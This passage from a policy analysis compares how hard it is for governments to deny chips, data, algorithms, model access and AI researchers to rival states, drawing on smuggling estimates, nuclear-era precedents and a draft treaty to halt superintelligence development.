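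This example assumes that AI systems can do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models research as many different tasks that depend on one another. Better AI gets more work out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. As long as a few such tasks remain, the people who can do them may limit how fast the rest of the research goes, so they become more valuable even as fewer researchers are needed overall. They might be the people who choose research directions, which Yao thought was a weakness of China's, or those who know how to keep a very large training run going. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it probably understates the disadvantage of having few chips.

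Automating research also depends on access to strong models. OpenAI has blocked users in China since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control wherever they operate. Chinese laboratories that comply have to automate research with Chinese models, which did much worse than the American ones on the scientific tasks in October's tests. They also have to divide their chips among running these models, testing new ideas and serving customers. DeepSeek's efficient designs help because they need less computation per token, so the same chips can do more work.

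In a smaller state such as Iran, automation may first make up for missing know-how. An engineer there who has never seen a large training run could ask a downloaded Chinese model why the loss has jumped and get advice that once required an experienced colleague. That would help a university train modest models with fewer specialists, but building a frontier model would still take thousands of chips that Iran cannot lawfully buy.

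## Whether researchers are the hardest input to deny

A government that wants to stop another state from building frontier models has to decide which inputs to withhold. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is the best choice. They rated each input on how easily outsiders can detect it, whether its owner can exclude others from it, how easy it is to measure, and how few suppliers it has. Compute scored high on all four. Talent scored medium on three and low on measurement, because nobody can count skill the way they count chips. Data and algorithms each scored low on two.

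These ratings are about governing AI in general. When a government denies technology to a particular state, that state will try to replace what it loses, and the denier loses something too. Five tests take this into account: whether outsiders can see the input, whether they can withhold it, whether the excluded state can replace it, how soon denial hurts that state, and what the denier loses.

### What smuggling and open weights did to chip controls

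Chips have been easier to smuggle than a "high" rating suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations alone add up to nearly 300,000, though prosecutors have yet to prove most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. Trade records also look suspicious. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

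The cases have continued in 2026. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers built with Nvidia's B300 chips and called a senior manager at Nvidia the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). On October 1, American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, for allegedly sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026), which describes that case, notes that investigators usually reconstruct such routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this is because export controls assume that governments can check who uses a chip after its sale but provide no way to do so.

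Large clusters are still hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

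Smuggling has weakened the chip controls without defeating them. According to Epoch's figures, smuggling increased China's compute by about half, but China still had less than a tenth of the world's total. Chinese buyers may also have paid 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled chips.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the controls, because they let a state skip the training. Sastry and colleagues warned that someone with moderate skill could use released weights to get around the need for training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the short-lived American export control on weights covered only closed models, so it would not have helped. The best open-weight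 models now come from China, so Washington can't keep them from Iran by regulating American companies. But a downloaded model gradually falls behind newer ones, and using it doesn't give people practice in training the next one.

### The six inputs compared

| Input | Can outsiders see it? | Can they withhold it? | Can the state replace it? | How fast does denial bite? | What does it cost the denier? |
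|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sites draw tens of megawatts, but a few dozen chips are easy to hide. | Mostly, though smugglers supplied about a third of China's compute. | China's EUV prototype had made no working chip by December 2025. | New sales stop at once, but installed chips run for years. | Nvidia's licensed data center sales in China reached $2.4 billion in one quarter. |
| Data | Outsiders can't tell what text a company has downloaded. | Much of it is on the open internet. | About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data in 2026. | Slowly, because a state keeps every copy it has made. | Websites would have to shut out ordinary readers too. |
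| Published algorithms | Anyone can see the paper, but not who uses it. | DeepSeek and Moonshot both adopted Muon, an American's published method. | DeepSeek develops and publishes methods of its own. | Slowly, because old papers remain useful. | The denier's own researchers would lose the same papers. |
| Trade secrets | Theft leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. | Partly, because staff who leave take what they know. | Yao Shunyu says Chinese teams can work out a proven method within months. | At once, but only until rivals work the method out. | OpenAI and Anthropic have hired former intelligence officers. |
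| Model access | Anthropic says it caught three Chinese developers training on its models' answers. | OpenAI blocks users in China, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. | Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. | Anthropic cut off two models within days in June 2026. | That shutdown also cut off American customers. |
| People | NeurIPS papers name thousands of authors but few frontier engineers. | A government can refuse a visa, but it can't stop Tsinghua from teaching. | About 97 percent of the NeurIPS authors working in China took a first degree there. | Refusing students reduces the supply of experienced researchers only years later. | About two thirds of NeurIPS authors in the United States took first degrees abroad. |

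### The case that people are the hardest to deny

Researchers are hard to deny to China by almost every measure. China trains most of its researchers itself, so foreign governments cannot withhold them. Researchers also choose where to go, unlike chips, which go wherever their owners ship them.

A state that tries to keep researchers from a rival often needs those researchers itself. Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it can't sell in China, but a California laboratory that can't hire a Chinese engineer loses her work, and a competitor may get it. Democratic governments also accept limits on what they may do to people. Sastry and colleagues say that privacy and freedom of association and thought rightly restrict the governance of talent, with exceptions such as education funding and visas.

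### The case against

Published ideas are even harder to deny than people, because a government can keep one person out of one laboratory by refusing a visa, but nobody can withhold a published paper from a single country. Sastry and colleagues note that the United States tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Small states also start with few experts. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that many universities in poorer countries lack advanced computers, current courses and specialized teachers, while large foreign companies pay graduates more than local employers can. The effect is similar to deliberately denying these countries AI, although nobody set out to do so.

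A rival could do the same thing deliberately. Suppose a country has 30 engineers who could lead a large training run. Foreign companies could hire 20 of them for $1 million a year each. The total of $20 million a year is less than Nvidia's average daily revenue from licensed sales in China in the quarter that ended in October. The engineers would go willingly. Scher and colleagues list precedents: a 1949 American law let in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons and high-technology scientists.

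Hiring researchers away would hardly affect China, where DeepSeek alone has named 356 authors. Researchers are therefore probably the hardest input to deny to a large country with good universities, apart from things anyone can copy. In a country with only a few dozen experts, they may be the easiest input to take away. A small state might use exit controls to stop them from leaving, but this would discourage its emigrants from returning.

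### What German science lost

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing buildings. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities after 1933, and Allied bombing later destroyed many of their facilities. Some departments lost many people and few buildings, and others the reverse, so Waldinger could estimate the two effects separately.

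Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its facilities reduced it by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies. Departments that lost buildings recovered, but those that lost scientists were still behind decades later. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most damage.

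The study is good evidence that people are hard to replace, but weaker evidence about how they compare with chips. Universities could rebuild once the bombing stopped in 1945, whereas a state under chip controls can't simply order replacements. Science in the 1930s and 1940s also needed much less equipment than frontier AI does, and a mathematician could work without any. Germany's own government, not a foreign one, drove these scientists out, so the study is most useful as a warning to governments that frighten away researchers they already have.

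### AI researchers and nuclear scientists

| | Nuclear scientists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers needed | At most 15 for a basic centrifuge in 1960, but from 750 to 3,000 for early bomb designs | 168 named contributors for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Employer | Usually the state | Mostly private companies |
| Secrecy | American law treats weapons data as secret from the moment anyone produces it | Developers publish many methods and guard others |
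| Mobility | Governments often restricted travel and foreign jobs | Companies in several countries bid for the same people |
| How fast skills age | Slowly, since a designer took five to ten years to train and old designs still work | Quickly, since the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months |
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |

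The counts for Kimi K2 and Qwen3 come from Scher and colleagues, who estimate that the top AI companies worldwide have about 5,000 technical staff. They think only a few hundred are critical. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a giant amount of compute. If so few people are enough, a state trying to deny researchers to another has to stop nearly all of them from working there, as with centrifuge engineers. China has many more researchers than it needs, but most countries probably have none of the 150.

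Most AI researchers work for companies, so a government usually has to ask to learn what they know. The American government, by contrast, owned its nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. No court has settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A similar rule for AI would come very late, since tens of thousands of people attend the main conferences and already know the basic methods.

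AI skills go out of date faster, which favors the state trying to withhold them. If the United States held an AI engineer for five years today, as it once held Qian Xuesen, and the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, the methods she knew would need about 180 times as much compute as the newest ones. Her general skill in running experiments would last much longer, as Qian's did. Stolen methods also lose their value quickly, so an excluded state has to keep recruiting people with recent experience.

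Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model with enriching uranium, because both depend on an input that few suppliers can make and that is slow and expensive to produce. The chip supply chain is narrower, since some steps depend on a single company, while each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But border guards can't detect chips by radiation, as they can uranium. The bigger difference is that nobody can copy a bomb, so a state that steals a bomb design still needs fissile material, while a state that steals a model's weights has the finished model.

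### Hard to deny, but not enough

An input that is almost impossible to deny may still not help a state much. Iran has able mathematicians and can read the published papers on training language models, but it can't lawfully import thousands of advanced chips. A state can usually get plenty of the inputs that others can't withhold, so its progress depends on the inputs they can withhold. For China, those are mainly chips. If researchers and compute are complements, as one of the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu suggests, more researchers would add little.

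Skilled people matter a great deal, though, when a state can smuggle in some of the technology it is denied. Smuggled chips are useful to China because it has engineers who can link thousands of them together and keep a training run going. Libya had nobody who could do the equivalent with its smuggled centrifuges. Chip controls therefore need much stricter enforcement against a state with many good engineers than against one with few.

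### Treaty proposals that cover researchers

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict researchers everywhere instead of denying them to particular states. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until they can do so safely. MIRI believes that building it with current methods would lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Inspectors would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

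The draft limits research because chip limits alone would become less effective over time. It assumes that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 14 in six years, fewer than the 16 that anyone could keep unmonitored. Barnett, who helped write the draft, cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, and at that rate the number would fall below 16 within two years.

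Members would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreads training over many small sites, or improves AI chips. They could not fund, host, teach or publish such research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, track their jobs, and place auditors in some organizations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people do frontier research.

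The ban would leave thousands of experienced researchers without their usual work, and a state outside the treaty could offer them jobs. The draft proposes keeping these researchers employed through a program modeled on the center that paid former Soviet weapons scientists. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 billion, which is expensive for a research program but much less than the large AI companies spend on data centers.

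Officials would have trouble deciding which research to ban. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that distinguishing benign from dangerous AI work is difficult. The draft treaty restricts only research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. *Article VIII* of the version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also restricts anything that makes frontier models more efficient to use. DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computation would probably break the website version's rule but might not break the draft's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance but leaves open which research they should restrict.

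Barnett concedes that tracking researchers would fail if they moved to states that refused to cooperate, and that a government might keep inspectors out of secret programs. But he thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers secretly because there are so few of them. The secret lithography project in Shenzhen is a reason to doubt this, since it had a prototype months before the press found out, though foreign intelligence services may have known earlier.

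AI systems that do research are a growing problem for the plan. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up the development of superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, and interviews with human researchers may miss that work. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which is why the plan relies mainly on controlling chips.

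Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more. They propose safeguards such as multilateral control. Their argument will mostly persuade people who already share their view of the danger. China already requires some AI staff to get approval for foreign travel, and a treaty would give it an international reason to keep watching them. The draft also lets a researcher's home government oversee the interviews, so an engineer in Beijing might have to answer American questions in front of Chinese officials and would be unlikely to reveal a secret state program.

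Voluntary restraint would avoid some of these problems. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Google dropped Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, after its employees protested. But biologists in 1975 had much less money at stake than AI companies do now, and if one company's staff refuse a project, another company can take it on.
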